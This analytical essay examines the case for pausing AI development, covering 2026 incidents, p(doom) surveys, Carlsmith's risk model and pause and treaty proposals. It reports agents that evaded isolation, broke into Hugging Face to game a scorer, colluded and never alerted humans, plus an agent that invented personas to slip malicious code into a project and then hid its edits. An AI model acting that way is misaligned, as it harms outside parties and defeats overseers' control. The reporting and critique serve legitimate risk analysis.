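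That is a large improvement, but the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert behaviour less common. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising tests, the difficulty premise 5 describes, but the experiment could not show how much.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they have to break into pieces of software through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each work on a task independently. OpenAI had meant to keep most of them isolated from one another and from the internet. Many got round both restrictions, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

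*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened during six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of the three researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both independent organisations that study AI risk. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

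Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how to fool an automatic scorer. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents had impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Fortune (2026) had reported earlier, in July, that the agents were looking for answers to the test. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously.

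The scorer did not make the check the agents were worried about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators could see from it that the agents generally had not mistaken the attack for part of the exercise. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real person under false pretences. But of the agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% joined in. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so.

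OpenAI's explanation of the behaviour's origins is most relevant to premise 2. OpenAI names four patterns: reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend), persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training had then reinforced it. OpenAI believes that agents began communicating without permission because they had been trained to work in teams on other tasks and carried the habit over.

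This is good evidence for the modest form of premise 2. OpenAI wanted models that solve problems, but training also rewarded cheating, and OpenAI understood the extent of this only after its models had attacked another company. It is not evidence that the models had any goal beyond passing the test and helping one another pass. Nothing in either report suggests a plan against people or a goal that would have lasted beyond the test.

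The evidence on premise 3, about resources and survival, is mixed. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group later, much like Bostrom's instrumental goals. But the agents showed little concern for their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, and coordinators recruited others that had little time left. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then concluded "Sacrifice rational." Bostrom's theory allows for this, since an agent may give up its existence to serve a goal it cares about more, but the behaviour doesn't fit the common image of AI as self-preserving.

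OpenAI was also careless, by its own account. It had turned off protections that its customers' systems have, to see what the models could do, and was not running its usual monitoring of the agents' reasoning. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

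In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that carelessness explains nearly all apparently rogue behaviour by AI. He says that a language model produces plausible text, which does not necessarily respect human norms. If a program repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries out the answers for days without supervision, he argues, it will eventually do something terrible. He compares this to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog to tidy the garden, and says nobody would call the dog rogue if it jumped the fence and damaged cars.

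Newport's point about negligence is hard to dispute, but comparing the agents to a dog with a trimmer understates how organised they were. Hundreds of them worked together for days to deceive whoever was marking their work. One of Newport's readers objected that his account sounds like the paperclip story, in which the system does not go rogue either. Newport's conclusion should not reassure the companies, because he thinks it is a really bad idea to build systems that act on plans written by language models, and such systems are central to their business.

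The attack also tested a disagreement about premise 5. Critics of the argument had predicted that early systems would try to escape control, fail, and give researchers something to learn from. This is roughly what happened. OpenAI, which calls the incident a "warning shot", delayed some training and began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. MIRI had predicted that people would see early signs and not act on them, which also happened for about six weeks.

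The independent investigation has limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted every important removal. They could not question the main research model, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

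### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Several similar disclosures followed. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that, of the cases known by early August, only the Hugging Face attack involved models breaking out of a closed environment. In the Anthropic cases and another OpenAI case, the outside testing company Irregular had given the models internet access by mistake.

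In the OpenAI case, the test's designers had also given the fictional target the same name as a real business, according to MENA Startup Digest's *AI Models Linked to 17 Autonomous Hacking Incidents During Security Tests*. A model told to attack the fictional company could attack the real one, if it could reach it, without having any unintended goal. Meta later reported that one of its models had hacked an outside service during a test in which internet access was also set up wrongly. These cases provide more evidence about how companies test their models than about what goals the models have.

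In one of the cases involving Irregular, the model showed some restraint. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. According to a news report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) on his blog, Google said the model had ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real. If Google's account is right, the same kind of mistake by testers can lead to different behaviour from different models, so the test set-up cannot fully explain what the models do.

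The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a case that is much harder to blame on a faulty set-up. It was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and had deliberately given them internet access to see what they could do in realistic conditions. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who ran the project, invented several people, and used them to persuade a real volunteer to approve the code. When someone else warned that the code was harmful, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look innocent.

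AISI said it had not previously seen risks of autonomy and deception show up so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The models had also been through their developers' alignment training, and both companies publish rules against this sort of deception. A model might still have been role-playing because it took the situation for a simulation, although the person deceived was real. But Transformer reports that at one point the agent recognised that it was on "real GitHub", the website where programmers share code, and continued.

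AISI's report also matters because it did not come from an AI company. Nathan Hamiel, a security expert quoted in Science News Explores' *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree*, suspects that companies gain from these stories because they can say, "Look how powerful our model is". The article notes that everything publicly known came from the companies involved. That was a fair warning about disclosures nobody else had checked, but it applies less to AISI's findings or to the Hugging Face attack, which the victim disclosed before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

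### Signs of improvement

Some results of OpenAI's investigation were encouraging. OpenAI retested models on ExploitGym with the instructions and software used with ChatGPT, and found that their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI already used elsewhere would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

Most of this is evidence of better control rather than better alignment. The underlying model may have the same tendencies, but external instructions guide its behaviour or external monitors catch its misbehaviour. The distinction may not matter much to a company that wants a safe product next month, but it matters a great deal to the argument about superintelligence, because a system that could defeat its monitors would be held back only by its own goals.

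Developers also publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. Anthropic rates the risk as low in its card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. In August 2026, automated research mitigated some known alignment failures. Such progress counts against the view that alignment is hopeless, particularly if AI systems can speed up the work.

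But a company's rating of its own model is not independent, and a low rating covers only that model. Someone can accept that Claude Opus 5.5 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still fear what Anthropic will build five years from now. Fixing known failures also doesn't show how many remain unknown. Before July 2026, few people would have thought to list agents joining a collective to fool a scorer that wasn't checking as a failure to prevent.

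### What campaigners do with the evidence

In March 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, a protester argued in an opinion piece for Fortune (2026) that the behaviour of rogue AI agents was a reason to shut down advanced AI development worldwide. The piece proposed controlling or eliminating the advanced chips that such development depends on. Such incidents show that developers do not reliably control the systems they already have, but concluding that more capable systems would be uncontrollable, and that a shutdown is the best response, also requires the rest of the argument.

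At a march in London after the July attack, Chris, the marcher who feared a jump "straight past" AGI, told reporters that his worry was separate from cyber security. He thought hacking was important too, but saw an extra risk in the largest systems, Yeni Şafak reported.

Stop AI has used a cruder measure, a running count of AI "felonies". MENA Startup Digest describes a similar tally on Felony Bench, a satirical website that at the time listed 17 cases, eight each for Anthropic and OpenAI and one for Meta. The site works well as a joke about the industry's love of benchmarks, but it has several problems as evidence.

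The word "felony" is doubtful. The main American law against hacking applies to someone who gains unauthorised access "knowingly or intentionally", as the legal news site Above the Law explains. The law has no way to charge a model with a crime, and the companies say they did not intend the intrusions. The legal question is still serious. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that 15 Republican state attorneys general had warned OpenAI that it may have broken the law and had instructed it to keep its records, though such a warning is far from a conviction.

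The tally also combines very different events. MENA Startup Digest mentions an Anthropic agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking software and removed people from a waiting list to get its user a place. This is a small but fairly clear example of a system harming other people in pursuit of its task, and it happened in ordinary use rather than in a hacking test. The attack on Hugging Face was far more serious. Reports of a single case can also differ. MENA Startup Digest says the OpenAI model that Irregular was testing escaped the test, whereas Transformer says Irregular had mistakenly given it internet access.

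Comparing companies by their totals is even riskier, because a company that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings will look worse than one that does neither. Google had no cases in the tally of 17, although Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Raw totals also don't account for how many tests the companies ran, so they cannot show whether models are getting worse or people are looking harder.

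METR has recorded 44 cases of agents faking results, escaping from tests or doing something their users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR, which doesn't call these cases crimes, wants companies to track them systematically and, in the worst cases, to let outside researchers run the models involved and examine the training data. This would be a much better way than counting felonies to find out whether a model had learned a bad goal or its testers had left its internet access on.

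## How likely, and how much risk is too much

A person can campaign against AI because it might cause extinction while thinking that it probably won't. PauseAI asks visitors to its website to imagine a test flight on a new aeroplane whose engineers put the chance of a crash at 14%. Hardly anyone would board, even though most people would expect the plane to land safely. PauseAI claims that, with AI, everyone is now boarding such a plane.

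To call a risk serious, a campaigner needs some idea of how large the chance is and how large a chance people should accept. A person's estimate of the chance is known as p(doom), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes as a wry abbreviation of "probability of doom". Every such figure is a judgement, because nobody can calculate the chance from past cases as an insurer does with car crashes.

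### Where the numbers come from

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the first survey, it asked how machines that outperform people at every task would affect humanity in the long run. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to the worst option, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports 5% again for the second survey, and 2% for a similar survey by other researchers.

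*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the third round, which had 2,778 respondents. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%.

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, long before the incidents of 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least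 a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

Newspapers often shorten this to a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, but the question also covers a future in which people survive without real power. The mean and median also differ a lot, because a few very worried people can raise the mean. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the median is 2% and the mean is almost 11%. The 14% that PauseAI uses for the aeroplane is the mean from an older survey whose median was 5%.

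About 10% of the 19,874 researchers AI Impacts invited to the fourth round of its survey replied. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, or people who build AI for a living may be inclined to view it favorably. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an opinion article about the 2023 round, argues that the survey's question about extinction itself promotes the idea.

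Some evidence supports that objection. In a different survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. Portfolio points out that the two results are compatible, since somebody can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more from day to day about deepfakes. But the 3% result suggests that many respondents had not thought much about the probability of extinction before AI Impacts asked them to estimate it.

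Forecasters with a good record are less alarmed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people who had predicted world events unusually well, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Even excluding answers of zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

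The institute later brought together a group of sceptics and a group of worried people to find out why they disagreed. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart, and weeks of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. The institute also looked for events in the next few years that would narrow the gap, but it expected one of the best it found to narrow it by only about one point. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity and the worried group gave 40%.

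People who choose to attend events about existential risk give far higher figures:

| Who | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |
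| Attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience before a public event at Harvard | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI development is unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |

Individual estimates vary even more. Soares puts the chance at 95% or higher. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, Bengio at 20%, Amodei at 10 to 25%, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, at less than 0.01%. It puts Hinton at 10 to 20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* puts him at 50%.

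These figures often cover different periods and assume different conditions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of extinction within the next decade was above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. People who repeat the numbers tend to leave out such qualifications or change them. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade", which would end the period about six years earlier.

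Repetition can also make agreement look stronger than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was exactly 10%, and they agreed with one another far more closely than human experts do. According to the paper, the models probably echo published polls and the choices developers made in training them. Someone who says 10% because they read that researchers gave that figure adds no more evidence than the models do.

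### Carlsmith's six steps

In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Joseph Carlsmith broke the danger into steps. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied these probabilities to get an overall figure.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can afford to build AI that makes and carries out plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
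| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look useful | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

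This method lets readers who disagree identify the step they dispute. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard might raise step 3 from 40% to 80%, which would double the overall estimate. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky thinks that calculations like this tend to come out too low, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, and small hesitations add up. If each of six steps really has a 90% chance, the true total is 53%, but somebody who cautiously writes 75% each time gets 18%. It is also hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have happened. By step 5, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, so the world's defences must have been worse than most people now assume. (Then again, damage on that scale might finally frighten governments into acting.)

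The first of these objections works only if the steps are in fact likely. If each had a true chance of 10%, a cautious person who wrote 25% for each would overestimate the total by a factor of more than 200. Multiplying does not inherently favour either side, because a pessimist can list everything that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those chances, which makes survival look unlikely.

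A simpler reason to think Carlsmith's 5% is too low as an overall p(doom) is that it covers only one type of scenario and only the years before 2070, as a commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* noted. Other risks, such as gradual disempowerment, would have to be added.

### The expected loss

These numbers alone don't determine what anyone should do. Half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. But when the survey asked what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the future, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the present one, as Portfolio reports.

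One way to use a probability in making a decision is to multiply it by the number of lives at stake. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, roughly two-thirds of the number who die on the world's roads each year. At 10%, the expected loss is 800 million. Both figures leave out future generations and any disaster that kills many people but not everyone.

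Campaigners disagree about how much risk is acceptable. One supporter of a pause said in an online debate that he would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new generation of GPT, because AI might cure diseases and help prevent other catastrophes. Another participant calculated that this risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths and called his view "wild".

A less enthusiastic participant in the same debate said he would want a pause only if the chance of doom were above one in three, but that it might be better to look at how much a pause would change the risk than at the size of the risk. A pause that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives in expectation. One that left the risk at 10% would save none, and one that handed the lead to a more reckless developer could lead to more deaths. He is right, so the expected-loss argument cannot justify a halt until someone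 has also shown that a halt would work and has accounted for the downsides of delay.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using these probabilities at all. In 2024 they argued that governments should trust a forecast only if it rests on a record of similar events, as car insurance does, or on a well-tested theory, as predictions of asteroid impacts do. Forecasts of AI extinction have neither, so they rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think people mistake for measurement because it is expressed as a percentage. Relying on good forecasters does not solve the problem, because skill at predicting elections does not show that someone can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance. They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates.

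Their objection seriously weakens any argument that needs the exact figure, and the tournament's results support it. The experts' and superforecasters' answers differed by a factor of several hundred thousand, so the expected losses calculated from them would differ by as much. But the unreliability of the estimates doesn't show that the risk is low. A government that carries on as before is also relying on a guess, that the risk is small enough to ignore.

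Philosophers raise a different worry, about tiny chances of vast losses. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. However unlikely you think he is to keep his word, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet. Arguments about extinction can have the same problem once they include everyone who might ever live. If 10 million billion people could live in the future, a one in a billion chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10 million lives, and almost any sacrifice to avoid it would seem justified.

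Campaigners can mostly avoid this trap by counting only people alive today and by denying that the chance is tiny. Doctors, for example, reasonably take a 5% risk of death seriously. The difficulty returns if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can tell 5% from one in a million, because at one in a million the expected loss is only 8,000 lives. The expected-loss argument therefore needs an independent reason to reject the lowest estimates. The July attack on Hugging Face is probably a better reason than any survey, since it showed a developer failing to control systems much weaker than the ones people fear, although we can't infer from it whether the right figure is 1% or 50%.

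### Precaution

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where nobody can reliably estimate the risk. The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden apply it to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They take it to mean that when harm could be serious and irreversible, governments should not delay preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain. They argue that the principle is part of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI because of the possible risk of extinction. They say most experts who warn of this risk think its probability is too unclear to dismiss, and do not claim that it is high. Druzin had already taken a side before writing the paper, by signing the Statement on AI Risk.

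Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires. In their version, uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, which supports some regulation but does not by itself support a halt. PauseAI goes further by demanding "provably safe AI", which puts the burden of proof on the company. It could not build a system until it had shown that the system was safe.

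Some other industries already have safety rules of this kind. A drug company must run trials before it can sell a medicine. The American nuclear regulator aims for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core, an accident that usually kills nobody. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade comes to at least 1% a year, which is at least 100 times the regulator's target. Someone who accepts the rules for reactors would have trouble explaining why AI companies should face weaker ones.

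One good objection draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm. If AI could prevent the next pandemic, stopping AI is dangerous too. Campaigners can answer that humanity has recovered from every pandemic so far but could not recover from extinction. That answer is reasonable if the threat is extinction, but weaker if it is some lesser harm.

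The other objection is to the word "provably". Regulators accept good evidence that a medicine's remaining risk is small, rather than requiring mathematical proof that it is safe. If PauseAI means literal proof, its conditional pause could last forever, since it may be impossible to prove how a system with billions of adjustable numbers will behave in every situation. A lower standard, such as the nuclear regulator's, would be possible to meet in principle, but it would require calculating the risk, and nobody has the data to do that for a superintelligence.

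### Consent

The argument from consent is that a few companies are exposing everyone on Earth to a risk that almost nobody has agreed to. Jacob Coxon made this complaint when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. An investor may risk his own money on a venture with a 10% chance of ruin, but he may not risk his neighbour's house without permission, even if the venture is a good bet and he promises to share the profits.

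Of the moral arguments, the argument from consent depends least on getting the probability right. The people who would die were not asked, whether the chance is 2% or 20%. The chance does have to be more than negligible, since everyone constantly exposes others to tiny risks. The argument also explains why campaigners are unimpressed when executives say they have weighed the risks and benefits carefully. Campaigners think the executives had no right to decide for everyone, however careful they were.

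A strict rule of consent would forbid far too much, though. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and a power station puts a whole town at some risk. Democracies let elected governments decide which risks to allow, and make people who cause harm pay for it. The United States government knows what OpenAI and Anthropic are building and has allowed them to continue, so a defender of the companies could argue that Americans have consented through their representatives.

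That defence has gaps, because most of the world's population cannot vote in American elections and no company could compensate anyone after an extinction. American voters may not approve either. A survey by the AI Policy Institute, which NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites, found that 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI development or slow it down. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and the figure combines two different policies, so it is weak evidence that people want a halt, though better evidence that they have not agreed to the present arrangement.

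A halt would also affect people who had not agreed to it. A cancer patient whose only hope is a drug that AI might discover next year would lose that hope. The need for consent therefore supports a public decision about AI, preferably an international one, more clearly than it supports any particular result. PauseAI's demand for democratic control of powerful AI follows quite directly from that need, but its demand for a pause also requires the public to agree to one.

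### The builders' own warnings

Campaigners often say that people need not take a protester's word for the danger, because the people building AI admit it themselves. The best-known admission is the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, a single sentence in which the signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it. More than a hundred professors of AI signed it, including Hinton and Bengio, as did Altman, Amodei and other company heads. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had proposed one sentence instead of a long letter so that people who disagreed about other things could sign it.

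Many experts signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, but it does not say how likely extinction is, how soon it might happen or what governments should do. These omissions allowed people with different views to sign it. Altman did so and could go on building more powerful models, while Krueger later told the Los Angeles Times, "We need to stop AI now." The statement is good evidence that many experts take the risk seriously, but not that they favour a halt.

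NDTV reports that Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some co-founders, signed an open letter urging the American government to coordinate a global slowdown.

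Cynics suspect that talk of doom helps to sell AI. They also think the big companies want regulation that would hinder new competitors, the Los Angeles Times reports. PauseAI argues that companies have the opposite incentive, since they usually play down the dangers of their products. It recalls that when a senator asked Altman in May 2023 about his old blog post on existential risk, he talked about jobs. It also asks why OpenAI would devote 20% of its computing power to safety if it did not believe in the danger. That example is less convincing now, because less than a year after promising the computing power, OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use it.

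*Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, reports that Anthropic plans to warn people who buy its shares that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks". The warning seems unlikely to be advertising, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because companies selling shares routinely list everything that could go wrong so that investors cannot sue them later.

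The charge of profiteering is more plausible against AI companies than against the people who work or used to work for them. In September 2026 Palisade Research released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance of extinction was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He also said he would leave if he did not think his work reduced the danger. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

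People who say such things on camera probably mean them. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and that it acknowledges they are not representative and too many of them work on safety teams. People choose safety work partly because they are already worried. The interviewees may also be wrong, since knowing how to build a language model does not make someone good at predicting what it will do to civilisation.

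LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, but his estimate of the risk is at least 2,000 times lower than Bengio's. Readers who trust these researchers because they build AI therefore have no way to choose between them. LeCun is confident because he believes that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that engineers can design whatever does lead there to stay within limits they set. If he is wrong about either, his reputation is no reason to share his low estimate, and the same applies to Hinton and Bengio if their reasons are bad.

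## What the groups demand

Campaign groups that find the risk unacceptable still disagree about what should stop, who should have to stop it, and when it could start again. The words "pause", "moratorium" and "ban" can mislead. A pause could last forever if nobody meets its condition for resuming, and a pause that governments write into a treaty is also a moratorium.

### From six months to forever

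The first demand was modest. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they did not do so quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories were to agree on safety rules, audited by outside experts, that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter did not say what should happen if the rules were not ready after six months.

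The Future of Life Institute's open letter also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* suggested measuring this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and most later proposals do the same.

The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its treaty proposal, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its competitors, which is why Stop The AI Race asks each chief executive only to promise to pause if all the others do.

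PauseAI (2024) proposed a longer halt, imposed by a treaty that every UN member state would sign. The treaty would forbid training general AI systems that have more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), use more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or are expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities, unless their safety could be guaranteed. An agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites would have to approve releases and training runs, including runs far below these limits. Even a safe system would need strong democratic control. PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, in which case it would never allow such training.

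PauseAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4 comparison with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It also asked for a faster way to make treaties, with no single country able to veto them, but said the process needs support from all countries. These aims are hard to reconcile because a country that cannot veto a treaty can still refuse to sign it.

Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban, has no need to define safe enough, since nothing would allow work to resume.

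The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, sets two conditions for lifting its proposed prohibition on superintelligence:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and
2. public support, described as "strong public buy-in".

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates among the statement's signatories, along with public figures from the political left and right. In August 2026, the Future of Life Institute put the total number of signatories at 134,015. The statement's page has also shown a probably older total of 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

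The statement is short enough for people with very different politics to sign, but it does not specify who would declare a scientific consensus or how a government would measure public support. It also forbids only superintelligence itself, so a company could claim to comply while building systems just short of it, without knowing exactly where that line was.

Two other proposals would let development continue for now. In their July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees ask for the means to slow AI development rather than for a stop. The treaty described in *New AI safety treaty paper out* would have a network of government AI safety institutes audit models above a compute threshold, with authority to pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. PauseAI's treaty would instead require developers to show a reason to continue.

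Four MIRI researchers have written the most detailed plan for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. MIRI published the draft in November 2025 and a summary for general readers in May 2026.

| Demand | What would stop | Who would be bound | For how long | What would allow a restart |
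|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months | The end of the period; new safety rules were meant to be ready |
| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general systems | All UN member states | Until it is safe, possibly forever | Guaranteed safety and democratic control |
| Stop AI | Development of AGI and superintelligence | All countries | Permanently | Nothing |
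| Future of Life Institute statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | Until both conditions hold | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research leading towards superintelligence | The United States, China and all states that join | No fixed term, potentially decades | A record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, and controls on misuse |
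| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Nothing immediately | The American government would coordinate a global slowdown | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Only Stop AI demands a ban in the strict sense. MIRI's proposed agreement would have no fixed end date, but MIRI intends it to end once superintelligence can be built safely, so it is a moratorium.

### How MIRI's agreement would work

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft treaty to cap training compute. MIRI later worked out many more of the details. According to its *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, it did so partly because members of Congress had asked what legislation would help. MIRI warns that its authors are not policymakers and not well versed in international law, and Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses.

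The United States and China would begin the agreement and other states would join later. These two countries would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body under the council would do the daily work of monitoring. The rules on training have three thresholds:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must first report its code, data and expected compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list.
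- Above 10²³ FLOP, nobody may do post-training, which means further training of a model after its main run. This stops people from greatly improving models that already exist.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model at all, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

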